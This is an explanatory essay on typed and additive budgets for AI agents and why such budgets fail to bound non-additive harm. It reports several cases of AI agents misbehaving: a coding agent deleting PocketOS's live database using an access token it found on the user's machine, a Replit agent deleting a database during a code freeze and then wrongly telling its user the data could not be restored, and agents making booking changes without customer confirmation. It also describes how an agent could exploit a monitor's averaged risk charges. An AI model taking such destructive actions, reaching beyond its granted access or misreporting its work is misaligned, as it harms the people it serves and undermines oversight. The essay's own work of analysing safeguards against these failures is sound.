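# Why additive resource accounting misses non-additive harms from AI actions

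## What a type-checked budget counts, and when it limits harm

Additive resource accounting limits a program by adding up what it uses. Someone picks a countable thing to track, called a metered resource, such as dollars, computing operations or bytes sent. The system records each use and stops the program before the total exceeds a cap, called a budget. Since the late 1980s, programming language researchers have worked on ways to check this kind of accounting before a program runs. More recently, *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) put a cap of this kind on spending by AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by operating other software.

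A budget limits use. The people who run AI agents mostly want to limit harm, and a single command can be enough to separate the two. In late April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, and it had been busy with a routine task. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*. The company's founder, whose account appears in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, said that one API call had done it, backups included. (An API is the interface through which programs send each other commands.)

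The cloud provider, Railway, later published the command, a short request to delete one storage volume. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the agent sent it using an access token, a string that works like a password, which it had found on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the account. It also worked on an old interface that deleted data immediately, whereas deletions made through the company's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway recovered the data and says the backups had only looked unavailable.

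A spending cap would not have prevented any of this. Sending a request costs almost nothing, so any allowance that covered the routine task also covered the deletion. When does a proof that an agent stays within its budget also limit the harm it can do?

### Types that count

A type is a label that a programming language attaches to a value, such as "whole number" or "text". The type checker examines a program before it runs and rejects it if the labels do not fit, for instance if the program multiplies a name by a date. Ordinary types describe what a value is but do not limit how often a program can use it. That is harmless for most numbers, but if the number is a budget, a program could copy a $100 allowance and spend both copies.

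The remedy goes back to linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. In ordinary logic, a proof may use an assumption as many times as it needs. In linear logic, an assumption is used up after one use. Linear types apply this rule to programming by requiring a program to use a value exactly once, so it cannot copy or discard the value. *Linear Constraints* (2026) gives the definition used in Haskell. A function is linear if, whenever the program consumes the function's result exactly once, it also consumes the argument exactly once. Wrapping the value in another structure, such as a pair, does not avoid this requirement, because to consume a pair exactly once, a program has to take it apart and consume each half exactly once.

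An affine type is slightly looser than a linear one. The program may use the value at most once, so it can discard the value but cannot copy it. Rust, a widely used language, treats values this way unless the programmer marks them as copyable. Khan chose affine types over linear ones because discarding part of a budget cannot make an agent exceed it.

Here is a short example in the style of Rust.

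```
let budget = Budget::new(100);
let (helper, own) = budget.split(30);  // helper holds 30, own holds 70
let own = own.spend(20);               // own now holds 50
let more = budget.spend(10);           // rejected before the program runs
```

The second line uses up `budget` and replaces it with two smaller budgets, one of which the program can hand to a helper agent. The fourth line tries to spend from the original, so the checker rejects the whole program. It would also reject an attempt to copy `own`, because the type doesn't allow copying. If the program never uses `helper`, 30 units go unspent, which an affine checker allows and a linear checker rejects. The subtraction and the test for whether enough money is left both happen while the program runs. The types prevent the program from reusing an old balance.

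All this depends on the program being unable to call `Budget::new` whenever it runs short, so the language has to block every way of making new units, including indirect ones. *Polynomial Time and Dependent Types* (Atkey, 2024) describes how much care this takes, using languages whose types keep running time within a polynomial of the input's size. In one of them, which Martin Hofmann designed in 1999, a program uses up a token called a diamond for each piece of data that it builds and can later loop over. It gets the diamonds back as the loop takes the data apart, but it cannot make new ones. A related system has no diamonds. Its programs can loop only by counting down from numbers given as input, and they may copy these numbers but not build new ones. That system also has to forbid copying functions, because a program can represent a number as a function that repeats something that many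 times, and if it could copy such functions, it could use them to build new numbers.

Graded types are more precise than "once" or "at most once" because they carry a quantity. Liepelt, Marshall and Orchard (2026), in *Same Coeffect, Different Base*, trace them to a 1992 refinement of linear logic that replaced "any number of times" with "up to this many times". They write □₂A for the type of a value of type A that the program can use twice. If one part of a program uses a variable r times and another part uses it s times, the checker records r + s. If the program needs three copies of something and each copy takes two uses of an input, the checker multiplies and records six. McBride, in *I Got Plenty o’ Nuttin’*, calls the number attached to a function its "unit price", meaning the number of copies of the input needed for each output. Grades do not have to be numbers. They can come from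 any system with a suitable addition and multiplication, and Liepelt and colleagues give one whose grades are security levels.

### Resource-Bounded Type Theory

Grades of this sort count how often a program uses a value. Mannucci and Thuro (2025), in *Resource-Bounded Type Theory*, count what it costs to run the program, whether in time, memory or the fees that a blockchain charges for computation. Their central formula, which logicians call a judgment, is

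`Γ ⊢_{r; b} t : A`

In words, the judgment is that under the assumptions Γ, and with a budget of r, the program t gives a result of type A at a computed cost of b. The budget r is what somebody has decided to allow. The checker works out the bound b from the program's text and passes the program only if b is no greater than r. The actual cost of a particular run is k, and the paper's main theorem is that k ≤ b ≤ r. In one of the paper's examples, a car's braking software has to finish its calculation within 10 milliseconds, so r is 10 milliseconds, and the checker must establish that b is within that limit before anyone drives the car.

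The checker computes b from the parts of the program. It adds the resource use of consecutive steps and, where the program branches, takes the larger branch's use, because the branch a run will take isn't known in advance. Suppose a test uses 1 unit, one branch uses 5, the other uses 8, and choosing between them uses 1. Then b is 1 + 8 + 1 = 10, so the program passes with a budget of 10 and fails with a budget of 9. A run that takes the 5-unit branch uses only 7. For several resources at once, such as a triple of time, memory and depth, the checker applies the same rules to each component separately.

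The guarantee covers only programs without recursion, that is, without functions that call themselves; for other programs, a programmer has to prove the bound separately. A computer has not yet checked the full set of proofs. There is also an acknowledged gap between b, which is an abstract quantity, and the software's practical figures for resource use, which come from a separate model. *Resource-Bounded Martin-Löf Type Theory* (2026) extends the framework to dependent types, which can depend on data such as the length of a list, and keeps the earlier system as its simplest part.

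The 2025 rules, as printed, can also undercount operations. Suppose a function calls its argument twice, and that argument is a function containing a single if-then-else. If every operation counts as 1, the rules count one outer call, two inner calls and one conditional, so b = 4. But the run goes through the conditional twice, for a total of 5. The rules count the body of a function once when the program passes it as an argument, however often the receiving function calls it. A grade on the argument should fix this by counting both uses. Still, the error shows that the bookkeeping can be wrong even before anyone considers harm.

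### From spending to harm

Suppose a checker has correctly established that a program's total resource use is at most B. The judgment contains a program, a type, a cost and a budget, but no measure of harm. Concluding that harm is also bounded requires three further premises, all about the world outside the program.

1. Harm per unit is at most k. An action that uses r units does, on its own, no more than k × r of harm.
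2. Joint harm is at most the sum of separate harms. The actions together do no more damage than one gets by assessing each alone and adding up.
3. The meter counts everything that causes harm.

The derivation is short. Let the actions use r₁, r₂, …, rₙ units, and let h₁, h₂, …, hₙ be the harm that each would do alone. Then

total harm ≤ h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ (by premise 2)

≤ k·r₁ + k·r₂ + … + k·rₙ (by premise 1)

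= k × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)

≤ k × B (by the budget).

The last line and the meaning of the first both depend on premise 3, which ensures that the list of actions and the sum of units leave nothing out.

All of this holds in some settings. One example is an agent that pays invoices from a single account with a $500 cap, where harm means money lost from that account. Each misspent dollar causes at most a dollar of harm, so k = 1, and the total loss is the sum of the losses from each payment. If the agent has no other way to pay, all the premises are true and the worst possible loss is $500.

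Whether Premise 2 holds depends on how harms combine. Harm is additive when the total from several actions equals the sum of what each would cause alone, as with the invoices. It is subadditive when the total is never more than that sum. For example, deleting a file a second time does no further damage. Harm is superadditive when the total is never less than the sum, and it can be much greater. If two people each steal one of the two keys needed to open a safe, each theft does little harm alone, but together they give the thieves access to everything inside. Premise 2 holds for additive and subadditive harm, but fails whenever the total exceeds the sum.

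The deletion at PocketOS fits premise 2 well enough, since one request did all the damage, but it fails elsewhere. If one request can destroy a database worth $1 million, then k is $1 million per request, and a budget of 1,000 requests gives a limit of $1 billion, which is correct but too high to be useful. Premise 3 also failed, because the token on the user's disk was a means of doing harm that no allowance counted. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period for undoing a deletion to the interface the agent used, which lowers the harm a single request can do. Abdelwahab also argues for tokens that open only what the task needs. Both measures bear directly on the premises without changing a budget.

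Other kinds of harm break the derivation at other points.

| What happens | Premise it attacks | A small case |
|---|---|---|
| Information aggregation: answers reveal more together than apart | 2 (joint harm) | One answer gives a patient's birth date and another gives the postcode; together they may identify the patient |
| Combined capability: several harmless means add up to a dangerous one | 2 (joint harm) | Two agents each hold one of the two keys to a safe |
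| Leverage: control over far more value than the actor has spent or owns | 1 (harm per unit) | A $10 fee opens a $10 million loan |
| Threshold effect: harm is small below some total and large above it | 2 (joint harm) | A bridge carries nine lorries and falls under the tenth |
| Self-acquired resources: the agent gains means of its own | 3 (complete metering) | An agent with a budget of $100 earns $10,000 and spends that too |

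Which row the bridge belongs in depends on what "harm per unit" means. In the derivation, it means the harm of an action taken alone. Any lorry alone is harmless, so premise 1 holds and premise 2 fails. Alternatively, k could be the most harm that one further unit can add, whatever has gone before. Total harm is then the sum of what each unit added, so it is still at most kB, and premise 2 is unnecessary. But k must now be large enough to cover the tenth lorry, which brings down the bridge. With one lorry as the unit and B = 10, kB equals the loss of ten bridges when there is only one to lose, so the second definition gives a valid limit that is ten times too high.

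### Pooled and separate budgets

A budget can still be useful against harm that is not additive. The owner of the bridge can effectively prevent the harm by limiting the total weight on it at any one time. That limit is a budget, and it works even though the harm is far from additive. However, the reason it works does not depend on kB.

More generally, suppose harm is at most F(r) when total use is r, where F never falls as r rises. If total use is at most B, harm is at most F(B). Premises 1 and 2 are no longer necessary, and F can be nonlinear or discontinuous, as long as F(B) is a tolerable amount of harm. Premise 3 is still necessary because the bound holds only if the meter records all use.

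It matters a great deal whose use goes into the total. A pooled budget caps the combined use of all actors, but many organisations give each actor a separate budget. Suppose harm is F(r) = r², where r is total use, and ten actors each have a cap of 10 units. Checked separately, each actor can do at most 10² = 100 units of harm, which adds up to 1,000. But together they can use 100 units and do 100² = 10,000 units of harm, ten times the estimate, without any actor exceeding its cap. With n actors, the estimate is too low by a factor of n. The actors need not conspire or know of each other, since harm here depends only on their combined use.

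When F flattens out as r grows, checking each account separately overestimates the harm instead of underestimating it, so the check is too cautious. If F(r) = √r, for example, the harms computed for ten accounts of 10 units each add up to about 32, while using all 100 units together causes a harm of 10.

To keep harm within 1,000 in the r² case, the pool can hold at most 31 units, because 31² is 961 and 32² is 1,024. The actors had 100 units before, so this limit may leave them unable to do their work. Separate caps also work if somebody fixes their sum. Ten caps of 3 units total 30, which limits harm to 900. But if anyone can add an actor, an eleventh cap of 3 raises the total to 33 and the possible harm to 1,089. Renewing an allowance also raises the total if harm depends on everything used since the beginning. A pool of 31 units renewed each month allows 62 units over two months, which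 raises the possible harm from 961 to 3,844.

With affine types, a program can split a budget value but not copy it. The pieces never add up to more than the original, so the budget stays pooled however many helper agents hold a piece. This protection covers only the code that the type checker checks. If two companies each run a well-typed program with its own budget of 31, they have two separate budgets, and neither company's checker covers the other's program.

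Typed budgets do not have to use addition either. Mannucci and Thuro require only that, when amounts from successive steps are combined, order and grouping do not matter, zero changes nothing, and a larger input never gives a smaller result. The rule x ⊕ y = (√x + √y)² meets these requirements. Under it, two actions that would each do 100 of harm combine to 400, and ten combine to 10,000, which is exactly right for F(r) = r². A checker using this rule could therefore enforce a cap of 1,000 on harm itself, with superadditivity included in the calculation. The Delegation Risk Framework also proposes treating expected harm as a budget. In either case, somebody has to supply the correct rule for combining entries, because the checker cannot verify it. For some harms, no rule that combines single numbers is enough. If the first and second keys open the safe together, but two copies of the first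 key do not, the outcome depends on which items are combined, and a total does not record that.

We can always define F(r) as the worst that anybody could do with r units. Whether a budget B usefully limits harm depends on how large F(B) is when B still leaves room for useful work. An engineer can calculate the load at which the bridge fails, and plenty of traffic fits below that load. For PocketOS, the worst that one request could do already covered the whole database, so the only safe budget was zero.

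## Token Budgets: a typed cap on what AI agents spend

AI agents can run up a large bill by repeating themselves, because model providers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system built in late 2025 in which two of four agents kept asking each other for clarification. The system had no rule for when the agents should stop, and the loop ran unnoticed for eleven days and cost $47,000.

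### The catalogue

Khan's June 2026 paper collects cases like this from GitHub. It lists 63 confirmed overspending incidents between 2023 and 2026, from 21 frameworks (software kits for building agents). In the most expensive, one user lost about $2,150. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In a third case, a component that only observed an agent used up to 2 million tokens in a single call.

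To find these cases, Khan started with agent projects that had at least 1,000 GitHub stars and kept those that offered a setting for limiting cost or had a bug report whose title mentioned runaway spending. Khan then searched the bug reports for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway". The catalogue includes 110 of the 167 candidates: the 63 incidents, 28 cases where a project's maintainers acknowledged that a safeguard was missing, 14 feature requests and 5 borderline cases.

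This method cannot show how common overspending is, because it selects projects partly for having the problem. It also leaves out agent runs that went well and closed products such as Cursor. To check the result, Khan drew a second sample of 20 popular projects without using cost-related keywords and found relevant reports in 12 of them. The problem is therefore not confined to the first sample, but the share of projects with at least one report is a poor guide to the risk in any one run. Khan also found no case where someone caught an overrun before a user had paid for it, but this evidence is limited because people rarely file bug reports about money they did not lose.

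### What the types prove and what subtraction does

Khan's remedy is a Rust library of about 1,180 lines. Its central type, `Budget`, holds a whole number of units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. A program can spend from a budget, split it or merge two budgets. Because the type is affine, the compiler rejects any program that copies a budget, spends the same balance twice or keeps using a budget after splitting it to delegate work. Khan wrote nine small programs that each break one of these rules, and the compiler rejected all nine.

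The library enforces the dollar limit while the program runs, because the checker does not track how much a budget holds. Before each call to a model, the library estimates the most the call could cost, using the length of the input, the longest output the caller will accept and the provider's prices. It subtracts this amount from the budget, or refuses to send the call if too little is left. Once the provider reports the actual cost, the library refunds the difference. For example, if a budget holds 100 units, a call that reserves 31 and costs 23 gets 8 back, which leaves 77.

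Let cᵢ be the true cost of call i, and let rᵢ be what the library finally deducts for it, after any refund. If every deduction covers the true cost, then

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ B

where B is the cap. The sum has to use the final deductions because refunds let a program reserve the same money more than once. Four calls like the one above reserve 124 units in total out of a budget of 100, but they spend only 92.

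The first inequality depends on good estimates and honest reports from the provider. The second is arithmetic, and the types prevent any part of the program from doing it on an old copy of the balance. Khan claims only that the types protect the bookkeeping.

The types do not check that a number of units matches the intended amount of money. Token Budgets defines 10,000 units as ten cents, but a comment in its worked example describes a split of 10,000 units as one cent. The program still compiles, and a programmer who trusted the comment would give a helper agent ten times the intended allowance.

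### Tests on live models

In the main test of the cap, Khan made 160 runs with two commercial models at four settings for output randomness. No run exceeded its cap, and the library never wrongly blocked a call. If the runs are independent, the true failure rate could still be nearly 2%.

Khan also gave five existing set-ups the same task, with a two-cent cap. All five overspent in 30 out of 30 runs. Three of them limited the number of steps, which is a poor way to limit spending when some steps cost far more than others. The other two tracked spending but checked it only after each call, so the call that broke the cap had already gone through.

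On single-agent tasks, a four-line Python counter did as well as the Rust library once it used the same advance estimates, so the types did not make the difference. The types become useful when several agents draw on one budget. To show this, Khan gave three helper agents a shared cap of 60 units, or $0.0006. Each call reserved 31 units and cost 23.

In the unsafe version, each helper checks the shared counter, makes its call and then records the cost. All three check before any has recorded a cost, so each sees the full 60 units, and together they spend 69. The usual fix is a lock, which makes the helpers take turns to check the balance and reserve money.

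| Version | Cap (units) | Helpers that ran | Units spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared counter, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, shared counter with lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, shared counter with lock (shorter prompt) | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

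Khan turned the randomness off for this test, so the 30 runs of each version are nearly the same run repeated 30 times. They show how the error happens but don't measure how often it would happen in practice. With a cap of 69 or more, the unsafe version would have stayed within budget and the bug would have gone unnoticed.

The locked Python counter kept to the cap as reliably as the typed budget. At 60 units it also got more done, because it let one helper work, whereas the typed budget's three-way split gave each helper 20 units, too few to reserve a call. The advantage of the types is that a programmer cannot forget the lock. Khan wrote the unsafe pattern in Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected each one.

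Few agents benefit from that advantage today. None of the 21 frameworks in the catalogue is written in Rust, and most of the incidents come from Python, which has no affine types. Khan connected the library to Rig, a Rust framework that people use in production, and gave it 40 tasks with a cap of five cents. It completed 22, refused the other 18 and spent 4.04 cents.

### Reservations, hidden tokens and reported spend

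The library's cautious default estimates reserve 4 to 6 times what calls actually cost, so it will refuse calls the user could afford unless the budget is larger than the work requires. For a company that pays its provider in advance, Khan calculates that 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each would tie up $3,000 a day to cover $500 of real spending. The library can instead request a token count from the provider before each call, which removes almost all of the excess but adds one to two seconds per call.

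Reasoning models are harder to budget for because providers also charge for the tokens used in intermediate steps, which the user may never see. Khan puts these at 5 to 50 times the volume of the visible answer. The library bases its estimate on the limit on output length, which does not cover these tokens, so it can reserve too little. For these models, Khan recommends using the provider's own limit on reasoning as the main control and the typed budget as a backup.

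The refunds also depend on the provider's usage reports. Catalogue entries show that these reports are sometimes missing or wrong, so Khan simulated a provider that under-reports, with 1,000 sessions at each level. When the provider reported half the true cost, 666 sessions went over the cap, and the average overshoot was 14%. When it reported a fifth, every session went over, by 138% on average. The library did not detect the overspending, because its own records stayed within the cap. If each recorded dollar stands for at most five real ones, the bill still cannot exceed five times the cap, but someone has to know that factor to calculate the limit. Checking the provider's actual bill after every three calls reduced the average overshoot from 138% to 23%.

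### Delegation without a type checker

Other systems enforce similar rules while the agents run, without proving anything beforehand. In Ye and Tan's proposed framework, every agent works under a contract that lists its task, tools, deadline and resource limits. An agent may give contracts to other agents, but a conservation rule prevents the budgets it gives them from adding up to more than its own. When one of those agents finishes early, its unused budget goes back into the pool.

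In a test with three agents and 50 research topics, no allocation broke the conservation rule. Yet in one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system stopped it. This can happen because the rule applies to the tokens agents are allocated, and the system counts the tokens they use only after a call returns. If the other two agents had shared the remaining 60,000 tokens of a 100,000-token pool and used them all, the three would have used 116,000.

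Khan's advance reservations are meant to close this gap, but they set aside more than is needed. The two approaches are compatible. When Khan ran Agent Contracts with a check before every call, it kept to a two-cent cap just as well as the Rust library did.

Ye and Tan also report a 90% drop in token use on 70 programming problems, from an average of 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The token cap probably accounts for little of that drop, because it was set at 50,000, well above the average even without a contract. The contract also halved the maximum number of rounds from six to three and gave the agents regular updates on their remaining budget. Agents with the contract solved 53% of the problems and agents without it solved 60%, a difference small enough to be chance.

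A split can also conserve the total budget without enforcing the cap. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a Python library that splits budgets at run time when one agent hands work to another. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts. If an agent with 100 units gave a helper −50, the two budgets would still add up to 100, which satisfies the conservation rule, but the first agent could then spend 150.

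The missing rule is that no share may be less than zero. A ban on copying would not have caught this error, because the program copies nothing. Khan's library enforces that rule by using unsigned integers, which cannot be negative. Sikaroudi fixed the error in version 0.0.4, along with another that had let agents continue after their dollar budget ran out.

### The bill and the damage

For all of these systems, the harm is the bill. Each unit spent causes one unit of harm and the losses add up, as with the agent that pays invoices from a capped account, so two of the three premises hold. The third is that the meter counts everything, which most of the engineering described above is meant to ensure. If it does, the cap limits the loss, but hidden reasoning tokens and under-reported usage can each make the count incomplete.

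The same cap does very little to limit what the agent does with the money. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a coding platform. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. By SaaStr's own account, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

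The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it. The Stack notes that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that also covers database changes.

CPO Magazine reports that Lemkin ran up $607 in extra usage charges on the project over about a week, including $200 in a single day. A daily cap of $200 would have allowed all of that work, including the deletion. A much lower cap would have prevented the deletion only if the money had run out first, because a command to delete a database costs about as much to issue as a harmless one. In Khan's delegation test, a complete call to a small model cost $0.00023, so a one-dollar budget would pay for more than 4,000 such calls.

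Replit's changes after the incident were unrelated to spending. Fortune lists an automatic separation between development and live databases, which keeps the agent's experiments away from data that matters; better rollback, which makes a deletion easier to undo; and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 is better documented because both the company's founder and its cloud provider published accounts of it. More recent reports of similar accidents are less certain. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* describes an agent that allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the reported loss of a finished season.

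An experiment by Sikaroudi lets us directly compare what agents cost with what they did. Simulated airline customers pressed an agent to change their bookings without first giving the explicit "yes" that the airline's policy requires. In the first run with Claude Haiku 5.5, an ordinary agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks, while an agent that could not use the booking tools until the customer had said yes made none.

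The ordinary agent's run cost $1.76 and the restricted agent's cost $1.64, so the costs don't show which agent broke the rule. The restricted agent's zero violations are less impressive than they look, since the same test for the word "yes" both unlocked the tools and scored the results. But the ordinary agent's 13 violations were real departures from the policy, and 8 of those tasks still got full marks on the benchmark because the final bookings were correct.

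A spending cap offers some indirect protection, because an agent that has run out of money cannot delete anything more. This could matter in a loop that would otherwise run for eleven days. But a cap can also cause damage if the money runs out after an agent has removed the old records and before it has written the new ones. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that an agent near the end of its budget should simplify its approach or ask for more instead of stopping abruptly. Foster also warns that limits enforced only after an agent exceeds them may come too late for irreversible actions.

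Foster lists money, time, computation and risk (the probability of an unrecoverable error) among the things a budget might count. Under a risk budget, deleting a live database would use far more of the allowance than reading it, even if the two commands cost the same to send.

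## The Delegation Risk Framework: treating expected harm as a budget

Foster's suggestion leaves open how much of a risk budget each action should use up. The Delegation Risk Framework, a website that Ozzie Gooen wrote with substantial help from Claude, gives the most explicit answer. Its unit is expected harm. For each way that a component could go wrong, which Gooen calls a harm mode, somebody estimates the probability and the damage and multiplies them. The sum over all the harm modes is the component's delegation risk:

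Delegation Risk = Σ P(harm mode) × Damage(harm mode)

The Delegation Risk Framework counts a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $50,000 data leak as $50 of expected harm. In *About This Site*, Gooen describes the work as exploratory. It took a few days to write, its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tested it at scale on AI systems.

Even so, the framework addresses the main weakness of a spending cap, because each dollar of its budget is by definition a dollar of expected harm, if the estimates are right. That leaves two of the three premises in question, the one about how harms combine and the one about whether the account is complete.

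### A bot with a budget of $500

The site's *5-Minute Introduction* uses the example of a bot that answers questions on Slack, a workplace chat service, using a company's documents. Ordinary code finds the relevant documents, a small language model writes the answer, and more ordinary code posts it. Gooen puts the expected harm from these parts at $5, $50 and $1 a month. The total of $56 is within the $500 budget, so the company can launch the bot. Gooen does not break the figures down, but the $50 could be a 1% chance each month of an answer that costs the company $5,000.

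An organisation can hand out this budget as it hands out money. In *Exposure Cascade*, a board accepts $5 million of expected harm, keeps $500,000 for its own decisions and passes the rest to the chief executive, who does the same. By the time the budget reaches the 200 frontline employees, $600,000 is left, or $3,000 each.

The accounts also show where a safeguard would help most. Gooen's research assistant has a budget of $2,000 and an expected harm of $1,770, of which $1,100 comes from the part that deploys code. Adding a checker that catches 99% of malicious deployments cuts the expected harm from them from $100 to $1. The new total should be $1,671, but the site gives $671 because it omits the $1,000 for code that is merely buggy.

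In *Linear Logic & Type Systems*, Gooen proposes holding allowances in linear types so that a component can't use the same allowance twice. Khan's library uses the same mechanism for money instead of expected harm. A longer survey on the site, *Linear Logic for Delegation Risk Budgets*, leaves the size of the allowances and the accuracy of the estimates to run-time checks. A type checker would not have detected the missing $1,000, because that mistake involves no copying.

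### Why averages add

The FAIR Institute warns in *How to Delegate Risk* that losses "do not add up the way budgets do". But average losses do add up, which is the best argument for Gooen's approach.

Suppose two components each have a 1% chance of causing $10,000 of damage, so each has an expected damage of $100. Together their expected damage is $200, however correlated their failures are. If they always fail together, there is a 1% chance of losing $20,000, and if they never do, there is a 2% chance of losing $10,000. The bot's $56 would still be correct even if one bad document made all its parts fail at once, provided that each part's figure is right and the damage from a joint failure is the sum of the damages from separate failures.

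Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, proves a similar result for agents that create further agents as they work. Here the budget is a probability, δ, that anything catastrophic happens. Agents can think and experiment in a sandbox for free. When one of them asks to do something irreversible, a supervising program charges the budget an amount aᵢ, which must be at least the probability that this action causes a catastrophe, given everything the program knows at that moment. It refuses any request that would take the total above δ. If Hᵢ is the event that action i causes a catastrophe, then

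P(at least one catastrophe) ≤ P(H₁) + P(H₂) + … ≤ expected total of the charges ≤ δ

The first step holds however the events depend on one another, because the chance that at least one happens is never more than the sum of their chances. With a budget of 5% and a charge of 1% per action, the program can approve five actions.

The words "given everything the program knows" are essential. Wang imagines that half of the candidate actions are harmless and the other half each have, say, a 2% chance of causing catastrophe. A monitor that rates every candidate at 1% is right on average. But if the parent agent can tell them apart and requests only the dangerous ones, five approvals use up the 5% budget while their true risks add up to 10%.

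The same reasoning applies when harm is measured in dollars. If each charge covers the expected harm that an action adds, given what has already happened, the expected total stays within the budget even when actions cause more harm together than they would separately. The charge for an action then depends on what came before it, so nobody can set it by looking at that action alone.

### Where the sum goes wrong

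Gooen's basic method prices each part separately. Take the safe with two keys again, and suppose a thief has a 1% chance of getting each key. Losing one key costs $100 for a new lock, but losing both costs $1 million. Priced separately, each key has an expected loss of $1, for a total of $2. If the thefts are independent, the thief has a 1-in-10,000 chance of getting both keys, and the true expected loss is about $102. If a thief who finds one key always finds the other, the expected loss is $10,000. Correlation didn't affect the expected loss when damages were additive, but here it raises it about a hundredfold.

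Listing "both keys stolen" as a separate harm mode would correct the sum. But 20 components have more than a million possible combinations, and somebody has to work out which ones matter. Gooen warns in the site's *Introduction* that AI systems with unknown capabilities also have harm modes that nobody has listed, and accepts in *Financial Risk Budgeting Methods* that interactions may make AI risk grow faster than the sum of its parts. *CENTRY* (2026), which divides a risk budget among a system's data, hardware and models, states that the budget limits the risk of the whole only if it also covers any shortfall from treating the parts separately.

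The sum can also be wrong because one part changes another's chance of failing. Suppose the bot's answer-writer fails in 1% of months when it has the right documents, and a failure costs $5,000. That gives the $50. In 2% of months, though, the document-finder fails, and then the answer-writer fails half the time. Its overall chance of failure is

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 50% = 1.98%

and its expected harm is $99. The bot's total rises from $56 to $105, still well within $500. The original figure was wrong only because somebody tested the answer-writer alone, with good documents. A test of the assembled bot would have given $99, and the simple sum would then have been correct.

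Finally, an accurate average can still leave out the most important fact, which is how large the loss could be. A $50 entry could stand for a 1% chance of losing $5,000 or a one-in-a-million chance of losing $50 million, which would bankrupt most companies. Hatmi (2026), in *The Flattening*, makes this point about firms where everyone relies on the same AI. Their losses are low in most quarters and very high in a few, so hardly any quarter's losses are close to the average.

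Banks have long budgeted for bad outcomes as well as average ones, often with a measure called value at risk. At the 95% level, it is the smallest amount that losses stay within at least 95% of the time. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a measure of risk should have. One is subadditivity, applied here to risk instead of harm. Value at risk lacks this property, as an example with two bonds shows. Each bond has a 4% chance of losing 100.

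| | One bond | Two independent bonds | Two bonds that always default together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Chance of any loss | 4% | 7.84% | 4% |
| Chance of losing 200 | 0 | 0.16% | 4% |
| Value at risk, 95% level | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Expected shortfall, 95% level | 80 | 103.2 | 160 |

One bond loses nothing 96% of the time, so its 95% value at risk is zero. For two independent bonds, the chance of at least one default is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is more than 5%, so the pair's value at risk is 100, even though the separate figures add up to zero. If the bonds always default together, the pair's value at risk is zero again, even though a loss of 200 is 25 times as likely as it is with independent bonds.

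Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. One bond loses 100 in four of those five percentage points and nothing in the other, so its expected shortfall is 80. The pair's expected shortfall is never more than 80 + 80, whatever the correlation. Acerbi and Tasche proved that expected shortfall has all four properties, according to *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015). It therefore gives the framework a sound way to budget for bad outcomes, because the whole is within budget if the parts' expected shortfalls add up to no more than the budget.

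Gooen prefers expected shortfall to value at risk, but the formula on the site averages all losses at or above the value at risk. For one bond, where the value at risk is zero, the formula averages every outcome and gives 4. For the independent pair, it gives 102. The formula works for losses that vary smoothly, but for all-or-nothing losses, like a deleted database, the average has to cover exactly the worst 5% of cases.

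Expected shortfall also depends on the losses themselves adding up. It is $20 for each of the two keys but about $2,040 for the pair if the thefts are independent.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates a budget based on value at risk. Fifty purchasing agents could each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company would tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a day. When a price alert prompted many of them to buy at once, every order passed its individual check, and the fleet's exposure averaged 2.4 times the limit. With a shared ledger that charged 52% of each order's value, enough to cover the unrecoverable loss in 95% of cases, none of 300 runs exceeded the limit.

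That result depended on the company recovering an average of 75% of an order's value. In another version, the alert also cut the average recovery to 25%. Orders placed in the rush then lost an average of 75% of their value, but the ledger charged only 52%. As a result, 59% of runs went over the limit while the ledger showed them within it. The ledger added the charges correctly, but each charge was set as if the other orders would not affect it.

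### Fault trees, Euler allocation and safety margins

Gooen anticipates many of these problems. In *Quantified Risk Budgeting*, the framework borrows remedies from fields that have budgeted for risk for decades.

The framework takes fault trees from nuclear engineering, which calculate the probability of a bad event from the failures that could lead to it. A fault tree adds the failures' probabilities if any one of them would be enough to cause the event, and multiplies them if they all have to happen. It can therefore represent the two keys, which a plain sum over the parts cannot.

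Gooen's example in *Nuclear Safety* concerns harmful code reaching a live system, with a target probability of less than one in a million per year. On one path, code review, automated analysis, testing and a human approver all have to fail. Their failure probabilities are 1%, 1%, 1% and 10%, which multiply to one in 10 million. Two other paths bring the total to 1.2 in a million, slightly above the target.

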